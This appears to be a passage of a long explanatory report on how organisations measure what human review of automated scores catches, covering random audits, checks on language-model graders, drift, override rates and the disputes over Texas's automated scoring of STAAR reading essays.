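The conditions look necessary but not sufficient. Participants in the heart-sound trial could judge the sound itself as well as the AI's recommendation, replay each recording as often as they liked, and reject any recommendation. Most were qualified doctors, but the group still accepted 42% of the AI's errors in the last block. Competence helped the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The AI Act also asks for awareness of automation bias, but training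 pilots about it made no difference.

Reviewers who have the authority to override a score may still have a good reason not to. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. An organisation can also discourage overrides less openly, for example by asking reviewers to justify each override but not each approval.

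Rules that require checking the results of review have the best support. A documented test of reviewers' accuracy, like the one the ICO expects, could show that a team corrects 224 scores and makes 223 worse, which proof of the reviewers' time, expertise and authority could not show.

### Green's argument and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and found two faults. First, they rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes without adding their own, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. Second, the promise of human review makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. Governments adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed instead of those who chose or built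 the tool.

Green would move the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

One reply is that reviewers failed under poor conditions, which organisations could improve. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that overseers need the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. The Swedish screening trial supports this view, since its radiologists did well with an AI. The heart-sound trial fits it less well, because its participants had power over the outcome and direct access to the recordings.

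Another reply is that imperfect review may still be better than none, but that depends on what would happen without the review. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound trial, people working with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than people working unaided. Review therefore helped if the organisation would have used the AI anyway. If it adopted the AI only because review made that seem safe, as Green fears, patients would have been better off with unaided doctors. Schlicker and colleagues, whose conclusion is close to Green's, suggest that doctors, who see one patient at a time, should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions with hospitals and developers, who can watch for shifts across thousands of cases.

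The last reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. It lets people explain themselves and supply facts that the machine never had. One example in the draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) issued in August is a job applicant whom a system rejected because of an incomplete employment history. The company would have to tell the applicant what was missing, and consider the new information if the applicant asked for a human review. Experiments on automation bias have little bearing on such a case, because the applicant has already pointed out the error and the reviewer doesn't have to find it. But this kind of review helps only people who know that they received a bad result and object to it, so it can't replace a trigger designed to catch errors nobody has noticed.

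## Measuring what review catches and misses

The queue's records don't include errors that never reach a reviewer. In the batch of 100,000 scores with errors of 1 SD, the records would list 4,779 reviewed cases, 320 of them with a wrong score. They would be the same whether the trigger had missed 100 other errors or 10,000. An organisation can therefore calculate the yield from its queue, but not the capture rate.

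Medicine has the same problem, because doctors tend to confirm positive test results but not most negative ones. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a heart scan given to 2,688 patients. Only 471 of them then had an angiogram, the invasive test that establishes whether a patient has coronary artery disease. That was 30% of the patients with a positive scan and 3.5% of those with a negative one. Among the 471, the scan had detected 195 of 200 cases of disease, or 97.5%.

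That figure is far too high, because the five missed cases came from just 44 patients with negative scans. If the disease was as common among all 1,265 patients with negative scans as among those 44, the scan missed about 144 people. Scaling up the positive group in the same way gives about 650 detected cases, so the scan found 82% of cases. The 95% interval is wide, from 68% to 93%, mainly because the estimate of missed cases rests on 44 people. The correction also assumes that those 44 resembled the other patients with negative scans, which is doubtful if doctors picked the ones who worried them.

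### Auditing unflagged cases at random

A random audit avoids that assumption, because chance picks the cases. (Texas uses a 10% random sample in its school tests.) People check a random sample of the cases that the trigger did not flag, and the organisation scales up the errors they find:

capture rate = flagged errors ÷ (flagged errors + unflagged cases × audited error rate)

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) develops this design for programs that search patients' records for a disease. Clinicians read the records of every patient the program flags and of a random sample of the rest.

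In the batch of 100,000, the two-SD rule leaves 95,221 cases unflagged, and 1,680 of them have wrong scores. An audit of 1,000 unflagged cases should contain about 18 errors. An organisation that found 18 would estimate that the rule had missed 95,221 × 0.018 = 1,714 errors. The estimated capture rate would be 320 ÷ (320 + 1,714) = 15.7%, close to the true 16%.

Another sample of 1,000 could easily contain 10 errors, which would give an estimate of 25%, or 26 errors, which would give 11%. By Tang and colleagues' method, the 95% interval around 15.7% runs from 11% to 23%. Auditing 4,000 cases would narrow it to about 13% to 19%, but at three minutes a case that would take 200 hours, almost as long as working through the review queue. The smaller audit is often sufficient. Here, even if the true figure is 23%, the rule misses more than three quarters of the errors.

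To choose a sample size in advance, Tang and colleagues estimate the number of missed cases from the program's probabilities. They calculate how wide the interval would be for several sample sizes and pick the smallest that is precise enough. Their example is a program that looks for returning breast cancer in the records of 3,336 patients, with sample sizes of 125 to 175 unflagged records.

The method assumes that auditors are always right. Suppose instead that they detect 70% of wrong scores and reject 5% of correct ones, like the reviewers in the earlier example. In 1,000 unflagged cases, they would report about 12 real errors and 49 false ones. The audited error rate would be 6.1% instead of 1.8%, and the trigger would look much worse than it is.

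If the organisation knows how often its auditors make each mistake, it can correct the result:

true error rate = (reported error rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

Here d is the share of wrong scores that auditors detect and f is the share of correct scores that they reject. The correction brings 6.1% back to 1.8%, but the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points either way, so the corrected figure is almost useless. When errors are this rare, auditors need to be more careful than the reviewers who work through the queue. A second reader checking the roughly 61 reported errors would remove most of the false ones but would not recover the five real errors that the first auditor missed.

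### When an audit finds no errors

If reviewers check n randomly chosen unflagged scores and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged scores is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if a share p of unflagged scores is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested software that releases thyroid results at a Beijing hospital. In a five-day trial, the software passed 4,540 of 5,913 samples. Two senior technologists rechecked 151 of the passed results, one in 30, and found no errors. The methods section describes an independent review of every result, but the results section gives figures only for subsets. By the rule of three, the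 error rate could still be nearly 2%, or about 90 wrong results among the 4,540 passed. Tang and colleagues' exact formula for audits that find no errors, which uses a stricter confidence limit, allows for up to 107.

If the software missed 90 errors, its capture rate depends on how many it caught. Staff rechecked about one in ten of the 1,373 samples it had held and agreed with each of those holds. The capture rate would be at least 94% if all the held samples contained errors, but could be as low as 60% if only a tenth did. The study doesn't show how many did, because it counted a hold as correct when a person would also have held the sample, whether or not the result was wrong.

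Over the next three months of use at the hospital, the software passed 43,224 of 57,488 samples (75.2%). This time staff rechecked only held samples. Of the 381 they examined, the software had held 36 (9.4%) only because a value fell outside limits that the team later considered too strict. If unnecessary holds had been that common during the trial, the chance of finding none among some 137 samples would have been about one in a million. Staff probably judged the two sets by different standards.

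The team widened the limits, which raised the pass rate to 77.8%. The median time to a result fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes. The paper reports no audit of released results from the three months or from the period after the change, so it does not show whether the wider limits let more errors through.

Rechecking one in 30 passed results for the three months would have meant about 1,440 checks. If these had found no errors, the error rate could still have been as high as 0.2%, or about 90 wrong results among all those passed. A sample with no errors is still consistent with an error rate that would produce about three errors in a sample of that size. When one result in 30 is checked, that corresponds to about 90 wrong results overall, however long the audit runs. A laboratory that wants to limit the number of patients harmed therefore has to check a larger share of its results, as well as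 checking for longer.

### Checking the models that grade other models

Developers of AI systems often have a language model grade the systems' answers, then ask people to check some of the grades. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade answers to long data-analysis tasks by comparing each one with a reference answer. To check the grading, three people judged 150 answers each without seeing the model's grades.

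| | People judged it wrong | People judged it right |
|---|---|---|
| Grader failed the answer | 212 | 9 |
| Grader passed the answer | 22 | 207 |

Reviewers and the grader disagreed on 31 of the 450 answers, and 22 of these were wrong answers that the grader had passed. The overall agreement rate of 93.1% doesn't show that the grader's passes were wrong more often than its fails, at about 9.6% compared with 4.1%. Because the sample had only 229 passes, the error rate for passes could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%.

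Average agreement can also hide low agreement on less common kinds of decision. In *ATOD* (Zhang, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges how well assistants keep track of several requests in one conversation. One of the researchers checked 2,880 of its decisions and agreed with 94.0%. Agreement was 81.6% on the most subjective question, whether an assistant's unprompted suggestion had been useful. The 190 decisions on that question made up less than 7% of the sample but about a fifth of the disagreements. The 2,880 decisions also came from only 100 conversations. A misunderstanding early in a conversation may affect many later decisions, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

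A second model may repeat the first one's mistakes, though it would be cheaper than a human auditor. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that one grading model had made with high confidence and put the same questions to three language models. The three models gave the same wrong answer in 218 of 252 verdicts, whereas independent judges would have done so in about 121. Some of this overlap may come from human labels that departed from the written criteria.

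Agreement among models is especially misleading when nobody has told them what to look for. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that analysed brain scans and counted every statistically significant result as support for a hypothesis, even when the effect ran in the wrong direction. The automated review missed this. A person found the mistake by reading the code and the results, and the comparisons supporting the hypothesis fell from nearly all to 12 out of 24. The team then added a check on the direction of effects to the software.

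### Blind and unblinded checks

Auditors who can see a score may accept it even when it is wrong, as reviewers often do. This makes the trigger appear to catch a larger share of errors than it does. If auditors accept a third of the wrong scores among the 1,000 unflagged essays, they find 12 errors instead of 18, and the estimated capture rate rises from 16% to 22%.

Xu and colleagues' work contains a rough comparison of human review with and without the automated label visible. An AI agent sorted wrong answers by the type of mistake behind them. People who classified 200 of these answers without seeing the agent's label agreed with it 81.5% of the time. For another 200, people saw the label and its supporting evidence and judged whether the label was appropriate. They agreed with it 89.0% of the time.

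The gap of 7.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the two groups contained different answers. But the second group was chosen to include borderline cases, which should have reduced agreement, so the effect of seeing the label may be larger than the gap.

The 94.0% agreement in ATOD came from an unblinded check, in which the researcher saw each decision and marked it as acceptable or not. This is an easier test to pass than matching an independent judgement. The similar agreement rates in the ATOD and LongDS-Bench audits, about 93% or 94%, therefore don't show that the two graders are equally reliable.

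Blind checks take longer because auditors have to score each case from scratch instead of approving the automated score. An organisation could show auditors that score after they record their own, so they can explain any difference without changing their first answer.

### Random and stratified samples

A simple random sample gives every unflagged case the same chance of an audit. In a stratified sample, the organisation divides the cases into groups, such as score bands or schools, then draws a set number from each. This guarantees some cases from every group, but the sample no longer reflects each group's share of the unflagged cases.

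In the batch of 100,000, 14,002 of the unflagged scores lie between 1 and 2 SDs above the mean, and 4.9% of them are wrong. Of the other 81,219 unflagged scores, 1.2% are wrong. If auditors check 500 from each group, they will find about 24 errors in the first and six in the second. Pooling the two samples overstates the error rate, at 3%, and understates the capture rate, at 10%, because the smaller group makes up half the sample. Multiplying each group's error rate by its size gives the correct capture rate of 16%.

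Xu and colleagues sampled roughly equal numbers of answers that the grader passed and failed, which makes both kinds of error easier to study. In that sample, the grader passed 9.4% of the answers that people judged wrong. On the full benchmark, it passed about 41% of all answers, averaged across the five models tested. Reweighting the sample to match that pass rate lowers the share of wrong answers that pass to about 6.5%.

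Stratifying makes an estimate more precise only if the groups differ enough and the sample is divided well. Even with the right weights, checking 500 scores from each group gives a slightly wider interval than a simple random sample of 1,000. The best division, about 250 from the upper group and 750 from the rest, would be as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,100. Tang and colleagues suggest starting with a random pilot sample and stratifying the remainder only if the gain predicted from the pilot is worthwhile. In their simulations, this helped when missed cases were concentrated in certain risk groups and made little difference otherwise.

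Every unflagged case must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for audit. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends random human audits of this kind as the default for checking AI graders whenever there is money for human labels. If auditors check one in ten cases in a group, each error they find there counts as ten errors. If they check half the cases, each error counts as two.

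Leaving out cases that auditors find difficult can make automated scores look more accurate than they are. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) checked 40 grades drawn from high, medium and low scores, but excluded any that the human checker was unsure about. Of the rest, 87.5% were within half a point of the human label. The exclusions probably raised that figure, and even if all 40 grades had counted, the confidence interval around it would run from 74% to 95%.

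### Comparing two triggers

A trigger that flags more cases will usually catch more errors, so a fair comparison of two triggers sets both to the same review rate. Suppose each flags 4,000 cases in a batch of 100,000, and 2,500 of those cases are the same. Any difference in the number of errors caught must come from the 1,500 cases that each trigger flags alone, because the triggers treat all the other cases the same way.

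The organisation can therefore have people check a random 300 from each set of 1,500, without telling them which trigger flagged each case. If 36 of the first trigger's cases are wrong and 18 of the second's, the first trigger catches about 90 more errors, plus or minus about 68, for the same amount of review. These 600 checks take 30 hours and show which trigger is better, but calculating either trigger's capture rate would still require an audit of the cases that neither flagged.

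An organisation can test many review triggers without new human work if it has saved cases with known correct answers. Chatrath and colleagues compared review policies for patient-record audits by replaying saved AI runs. This worked because the decision to call a clinician came after the AI had finished. If a reviewer steps in partway through a run and changes what the AI does next, each policy needs new runs.

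Choosing the best of many triggers on one set of cases favours triggers that did well on that set by chance. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it, unchanged, on another 375. One system's estimated accuracy on the second set was 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but the lower confidence limit was about 72.5%, so the system failed the test. These estimates assume that clinicians are right in 90% of the cases they review.

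Confidence thresholds cannot always produce equal review rates. In that study, Gemini-3.1-Pro produced only five different confidence values across 750 cases, so moving the threshold by one step moved a large block of cases into or out of review. An organisation can solve this by randomly selecting which cases with the same value to review.

### Running a new trigger silently

Before a new trigger takes effect, the organisation can run it in the background on live cases. The software records which cases the new trigger would have flagged, while the old trigger still decides which ones go to review. The records show what the new review rate would be and how much it would vary from day to day.

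Logging which cases a new trigger would flag doesn't reveal its capture rate if people still review only the cases that the old trigger flags. To find out whether the new trigger's extra cases contain errors, the organisation has to add an unmarked sample of them to the review queue. It also has to audit some cases that neither trigger flags. It should track the cases that only the old trigger flags too, since reviewers will stop seeing those after the switch.

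Tests with invented cases are a poor substitute for tests with real ones. Before their five-day trial, Gao, Ma and colleagues ran 503 simulated thyroid cases through the software. As intended, it passed all 196 normal cases and held the other 307 for review. Only three of those 307 represented a measurement error, and the rest represented patients with a thyroid or related disorder. The test confirmed that the software followed its rules, but provided little evidence that the rules would catch real errors.

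### Watching for drift

A capture rate measured in January may be wrong by June, because the scorer, the trigger or the cases have changed. Such gradual change is called drift. Average scores, the review rate and the share of cases with missing data take no extra work to track and can reveal a sudden shift within hours. These figures can't show whether more scores are wrong, so the random audit has to continue.

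Small regular audits detect drift slowly. Suppose an organisation checks 100 unflagged cases a week, with the same error rate as in the batch of 100,000. It would find about two errors in an average week, and might investigate whenever it found five or more. Even if the error rate stayed the same, that would happen by chance about one week in 31. If the error rate doubled, it would happen in only 28% of weeks, so the organisation would typically take about a month to notice.

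Adding up results over several weeks helps, but checking the running total every week makes an ordinary 95% interval less reliable. The interval is designed for a single look at a time chosen in advance, and each extra look adds another chance to be misled. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, which is a wider interval designed for repeated looks, contained it throughout in 99.5%. The sequence's guarantee holds only while the true rate stays the same, so a change in the scorer requires a new sequence.

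Error rates measured on old cases can mislead even when the scorer hasn't changed. Ameur and colleagues quote an earlier analysis of three AI graders that judged whether software agents had completed tasks on websites. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

A grader's error rates can change when it scores a new system, so correcting the results with the old rates can bias them. For example, a grader might pass 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones from one system, but only 60% of right answers from a new system that writes longer ones. If half of the new system's answers are right, the grader passes 35% of them, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimate of 31% instead of 50%. In a simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that reusing old error rates biased the results by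 as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits of each agent's own work kept the bias below 0.3 points, although a single estimate was still off by about 2 points on average.

Under Chatrath and colleagues' rules, whether a new audit is needed depends on what has changed. A new cost or accuracy target only requires recalculating from existing results. If the definition of a correct answer changes, staff can rescore saved cases, provided the records contain everything the new definition needs. A new model, new tools or a different population of cases requires running and testing the whole system again.

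### Why overrides become less common

Organisations often track the override rate, the share of reviewed scores that people change, because they can calculate it from the queue's existing records. A fall in that rate is hard to interpret. In the two-SD queue, reviewers override 9.4% of cases if they correct 70% of wrong scores and wrongly change 5% of correct ones. The table shows three ways the rate could fall to 7.2%.

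| What has changed | Wrong scores in the queue | Wrong scores corrected | Correct scores overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 320 | 70% | 5% | 9.4% |
| The scorer makes half as many errors | 160 | 70% | 5% | 7.2% |
| Reviewers miss more errors | 320 | 38% | 5% | 7.2% |
| Reviewers spoil fewer correct scores | 320 | 70% | 2.7% | 7.2% |

Two of these changes are good and one is very bad. A manager who assumes the scorer has improved might cut the number of reviewers just when the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

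When reviewers correct fewer scores, planted errors show whether the scorer has improved or the reviewers have become less attentive. They can also help keep reviewers alert. If the organisation adds 100 cases with known errors to the queue and reviewers still correct about 70 of them, their attention has not slipped, but if they correct only about 38, it has. Twenty planted errors would be too few, because chance alone could produce 10 or 11 corrections in either situation. The random audit provides a second test. If the scorer makes half as many errors, the error rate among unflagged cases should also fall by about half.

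A second person can reread the overrides, without seeing the first reviewer's decision, to check whether reviewers have become better at leaving correct scores alone. Planted errors can't measure this. If reviewers were changing fewer correct scores, about a third of the overrides would be mistaken, compared with about two thirds in the other two situations.

The capture rate counts every error that reaches a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer corrects it. Multiplying it by the rate at which reviewers correct planted errors gives an estimate of the share of all errors that review corrects. For the two-SD queue, that is 16% × 70%, or about 11%.

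Planted errors give an accurate catch rate only if they are as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers will notice a zero on an excellent essay more easily than a score that is 1 SD too high, so a test built from obvious mistakes will overstate how much they catch. Real errors from past audits make better test cases. The organisation also needs to keep the difficulty constant from month to month, or reviewers will seem more attentive when the planted errors have only become easier.

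## A large system in use: school essays in Texas

In spring 2024, an automated scorer marked 9,690,388 written answers from Texas's reading tests, and people also scored 28.2% of them. About a third of the answers that people read were chosen at random, so they can be used to estimate what the other review triggers caught and missed. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the figures for every question. No similar report seems to be public for the 2025 or 2026 tests.

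The tests, known as STAAR, cover grades 3 to 8 and two high-school courses, English I and English II. Each test had two short questions and an essay. One short question, worth one point, asked pupils to rewrite sentences, and the other, worth two points, asked about a passage they had read.

Essays earn up to six points for ideas and four for spelling, grammar and other conventions. When people score an essay, two readers each give up to three points for ideas and two for conventions, and their scores are added. If the readers are more than a point apart on either, an expert reads the essay and the expert's score counts double. The automated scorer imitates this with two models, each trained to predict one reader's scores.

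### How an answer reaches a person

The system sorts answers in four steps.

1. Simple rules pick out answers that can't earn points, such as blanks, "I don't know", essays of fewer than nine words and essays that mostly copy the passage. These answers get a condition code and a score of zero, and nobody reads them.
2. Chance selects 10% of the remaining answers for human scoring.
3. Answers with any of three other condition codes go to expert readers. One code marks answers full of words that the scorer doesn't know. Another marks unusual scores, for example when the two models are more than a point apart. The third predicts that a reader would reject the answer as unscorable.
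4. Answers whose confidence scores fall below the 10th percentile also go to people.

Readers don't see the machine's score, and their own score is final, even for answers in the random sample.

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Condition code | 1.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
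| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

A threshold at the 10th percentile sent 16.4% of answers to people because two versions of the scorer each applied it. The developers trained the first version on earlier trials of the questions. A few days after the tests ended, they rebuilt the scorer with readers' scores from the random sample and ran it on every answer. An answer went to a person if either version had low confidence in its score. If each version flagged exactly 10% of answers and both flagged the same 3.6%, the total would be 10 + 10 − 3.6 = 16.4%.

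In the live test, 24.3% of grade 7 essays went to people because of low confidence, compared with 12.0% of English II essays. The grade 7 share was above 20%, the most that two lists of 10% can cover. The developers had set the percentiles on separate samples of answers, so more than 10% of the answers in the live test could fall below the threshold.

The agency has considered letting only the rebuilt version flag answers. To keep the share of answers that people read at 25%, it would raise the threshold or enlarge the random sample. Raising the threshold would probably make better use of readers' time than enlarging the sample, because the rebuilt version produces the scores that count.

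The random sample leaves out one large group, the answers that get an automatic zero. The rules in the first step assign these zeros before the sample is drawn, so no human reads those answers. About 10% of essays, or some 320,000, received a zero this way. In grade 3 the share was 15.7%, mainly because 9.6% of essays were too short and 5.4% copied too much. Most of these zeros are probably right, but the audit can't show how many are wrong.

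### What the confidence trigger caught

The machine and human scores matched on 87.1% of short answers in the random sample, but on only 72.5% of those flagged for low confidence. If every mismatch counts as a machine error, 27.5% of the flagged answers had errors, about twice the 12.9% in the random sample.

Low confidence sent about 18% of the short answers outside the random sample to people. The capture rate was therefore roughly

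0.18 × 27.5 ÷ 12.9 = 0.38

The confidence trigger caught a little under 40% of the disagreements. This estimate assumes that the random sample resembles the other answers, and it gives all 16 short questions equal weight. Calculating the rate question by question, without the answers that had condition codes, gives 41%. The trigger caught about 62% of disagreements on the sentence-rewriting questions but only 37% on the questions about a passage, where disagreements were far more common. A reader would have given a different score to about 9% of the short answers that kept a machine score.

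Many of those differences would come from the human reader. Two people scoring the same short answer agreed 84.8% of the time in the random sample, less often than the machine agreed with the human score. Among low-confidence answers, two people agreed 78.9% of the time.

A machine can agree with human readers more often than they agree with each other because it is more consistent. Suppose a typical reader gives the majority score, the one most readers would give, 92% of the time. Two such readers working independently would both give that score about 85% of the time (0.92 × 0.92). A machine that gives it 95% of the time would match a reader about 87% of the time (0.95 × 0.92), as the machine in Texas did. For low-confidence answers, the same reasoning implies that readers give the majority score about 89% of the time and the machine about 82%.

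By this rough calculation, human scoring improved the results for low-confidence answers by about seven in every 100. In the random sample it made them worse by two or three in every 100, because the reader's score replaced a machine score that agreed with the majority more often. The calculation treats the majority view as correct and ignores cases in which two scorers make the same mistake. It also slightly favours the machine, since experts had already settled some of the human scores.

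Another weakness of a percentile threshold is that, like any quota, it sends answers to people even on questions the machine scores well. On the English I sentence question, the machine matched the human score on 98.2% of the random sample. Readers still scored 75,321 low-confidence answers to that question, and the machine matched them on 95.1%, slightly more often than two readers matched each other (94.6%). On the English II question about a passage, the machine matched the human score on only 59.6% of low-confidence answers, while two readers agreed on 76.6%. Moving readers from the first question to the second would have caught more errors.

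### Unknown words and unusual scores

Experts read about 65,000 answers that the final version of the scorer had flagged for unknown vocabulary. They scored 97% to 100% of them zero, depending on the question, and the machine's scores agreed closely with theirs. Review therefore changed little, and the Texas Education Agency has suggested that these answers might not need it, though perhaps a few hundred pupils did earn points. If the agency stops sending these answers to experts, it could include them in the random sample so that someone would notice if the scorer began flagging good answers.

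Nearly 30,000 essays received the code for unusual scores, and experts gave them the full range of scores. In grade 3, only 8% received zero for ideas, and 56% received two out of six. An automatic zero would have been wrong for most of these essays. But the published figures include only the experts' scores, not the machine's, so it's impossible to tell from them how many scores the review changed.

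### How far readers agree on essays

People agree less on essays than on short answers. In the random sample, two readers gave the same score for ideas (0 to 3) an average of 64% of the time. The two models matched the readers 66% and 69% of the time. Among low-confidence essays, two readers agreed 54% of the time.

The final score for ideas runs from 0 to 6, which leaves more room for differences. In the random sample, the machine's final score matched the human one for 54% of essays and was at least two points off for 10%. Among low-confidence essays, 38% matched and 18% were at least two points off. The confidence trigger therefore flagged a little under 40% of the essays with gaps of two points or more, about the same share as for disagreements on short answers.

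Human scoring was also too slow to supply all the scores that could have been used to rebuild the automated scorer. When the developers rebuilt it, they had usable human scores for only 17.4% of the essays in the random sample. For English II, they had scores for 2,515 of 41,233 essays. Two readers had agreed on most of the essays scored in time, so the scorer was trained mainly on the easier cases.

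All 24 questions met the agency's standards on the full random sample. One standard for short answers was that agreement between machine and human scores could be no more than 5.25 percentage points below agreement between two readers. The English II question about a passage narrowly failed this standard for boys and for pupils still learning English. The standards apply only to averages across pupils.

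### The districts' complaints

School districts started questioning the scores soon after the agency introduced the automated scorer in December 2023. NBC DFW quoted the Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, as saying that 45% to 50% of pupils, depending on the grade, were scoring zero on written answers. Several other superintendents had noticed the same thing.

In the 2024 random sample, readers gave zero for ideas more often than the machine did on all eight essay questions. In grade 5, readers gave zero to 47% of essays and the machine to 38%. The sample therefore does not support the idea that the machine caused most of the zeros. However, these figures leave out answers with condition codes, so they don't cover zeros from the automatic rules.

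Districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), Dallas ISD sent in 5,420 tests that year, and 35% came back with a higher score. Across the state, districts had submitted about 21,600 reading tests by late July, and nearly 6,200 scores, or 28%, had changed. At one Dallas high school, seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing it, and some no longer had to take a remedial class.

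The agency charges $50 for each request that leaves the score unchanged. If the fee applied to every unchanged test, Dallas paid about $176,000, or $93 for each score that rose. The high school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 of their own. Getting this kind of review can therefore depend on whether a pupil's district is willing to pay. Writing for a Texas teachers' association, Cave (2025) argues in *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* that districts with tight budgets must either accept doubtful scores or find the money to challenge them.

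Rescoring can also come too late for decisions that depend on the scores. Texas gives each school and district a rating from A to F, based largely on the tests. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the ratings released in August 2025 did not account for 4,370 rescoring requests from Arlington, a district near Dallas. CBS News reported in *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* that six Arlington schools later gained a letter grade and 38 others gained points. The district's rating rose from 76 to 77.

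### Why 28% and 35% are not error rates

Districts chose which tests to send, and the fee gave them a reason to pick those most likely to gain. Menchaca reports 64,489 requests in spring 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. More than 13,300 of them led to higher scores, or about 21%, compared with 28% in the incomplete 2025 count. The success rate would be expected to fall if districts had sent their strongest cases first, though better scoring could also explain some of the drop.

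Scores could not fall on review, so the figures count only increases. In the 2024 random sample, the human score for ideas differed from the machine's for 46% of essays. The average scores were close, which suggests that the human score was higher about as often as it was lower. If so, rescoring essays picked at random would have raised about 23% of scores for ideas alone. Even if the machine had no bias against pupils and districts chose tests at random, review could therefore raise a share of scores not far below the statewide 28%.

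Of the results that rose in 2026, people had given 42% of the original scores and the machine 58%. People score only about a quarter of written answers, so their scores made up a disproportionate share of the corrections. This doesn't prove that people are less accurate, because the triggers send them the harder answers. But human scoring also left errors, so the 35% in Dallas can't all be due to the machine.

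An agency official told the superintendent in Alpine, where 37% of 79 rescored tests received higher scores, that the changes reflected "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". The superintendent accepted that scoring varies, but objected that the school ratings treat the scores as exact. The agency says that scoring every test by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results.

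The agency's argument that the corrections are a tiny part of the total is weaker. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) puts them at less than 0.5% of written answers in the spring 2026 reading tests, which 3.2 million pupils took. That figure isn't an error rate either, because districts asked for rescoring of only about 2% of the tests and it leaves out any mistakes in the rest.

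### The third-grade scores

The third-grade results are the strongest evidence against the system. Dallas submitted roughly 450 third-grade tests in 2025, and 85% received higher scores. Nearly 40% gained at least four points on the ten-point essay scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted gained points. Excluding third grade, about 30% of the tests Dallas submitted received higher scores.

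Selection, one-way corrections and ordinary disagreement between readers affect every grade, so they can't easily explain why third grade was so different. Districts may have been more selective in that grade, perhaps sending only good essays with very low scores. Even then, about 180 Dallas pupils had scores four or more points below what a second scorer gave them, and gaps that large are hard to explain as normal variation. In the 2024 random sample, the machine's score for ideas was two or more points off in only 7% of third-grade essays.

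The 2024 figures don't point to a general bias against third graders. In the random sample, readers gave them an average of 3.47 points out of ten, and the machine gave them 3.38. The fault may therefore have been new in 2025, or it may have been in the automatic zeros, which were most common in third grade and aren't in the random sample. A wrong zero would also explain a gain of four points or more. This is only a guess, because the reported figures don't show whether a model, a rule or a person gave the original scores.

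The agency could settle the question by breaking down the third-grade corrections in this way. It could also have two experts score a random sample of third-grade essays, including those with automatic zeros, without seeing the earlier scores. If the experts raised scores far more often than they lowered them, the original scoring was at fault. If they raised and lowered scores equally often, the high success rate came mostly from the districts' choice of tests.

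### The July 2025 ruling

The lawsuit over the scores concerned the 2024 tests, so the court did not consider the third-grade results from 2025. Five districts sued the state's education commissioner in August 2024 to stop the agency from publishing that year's school ratings, and 28 more joined them. One of their four arguments was that the automated scoring was unreliable. A trial court blocked the ratings. On 3 July 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals lifted the block and dismissed the case in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025).

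The districts' witnesses described results they couldn't explain, including a drop of eight percentage points in fifth-grade science. They also said that human rescoring raised the scores of many tests they had questioned. The state replied with testimony from members of its technical advisory committee. Andrew Ho, a testing specialist at Harvard, said the automated scorer did better than a second human reader would, and that the low results reflected a real decline in achievement. The fifth graders had been in first grade when schools closed for the pandemic.

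The districts called no testing experts, and the court held that doubts from experienced educators could not rebut expert evidence. It added that some strange patterns will appear by chance among more than 100 million test answers. The judges also wrote that a score changed on rescoring shows whether the machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

That is true of any one essay, but a large set of rescored essays can show which scorer is at fault. If rescoring could lower scores as well as raise them, a random sample from an unbiased machine should show about as many falls as rises. The agency's rule against lowering scores protects pupils, but it removes the falls from that comparison.

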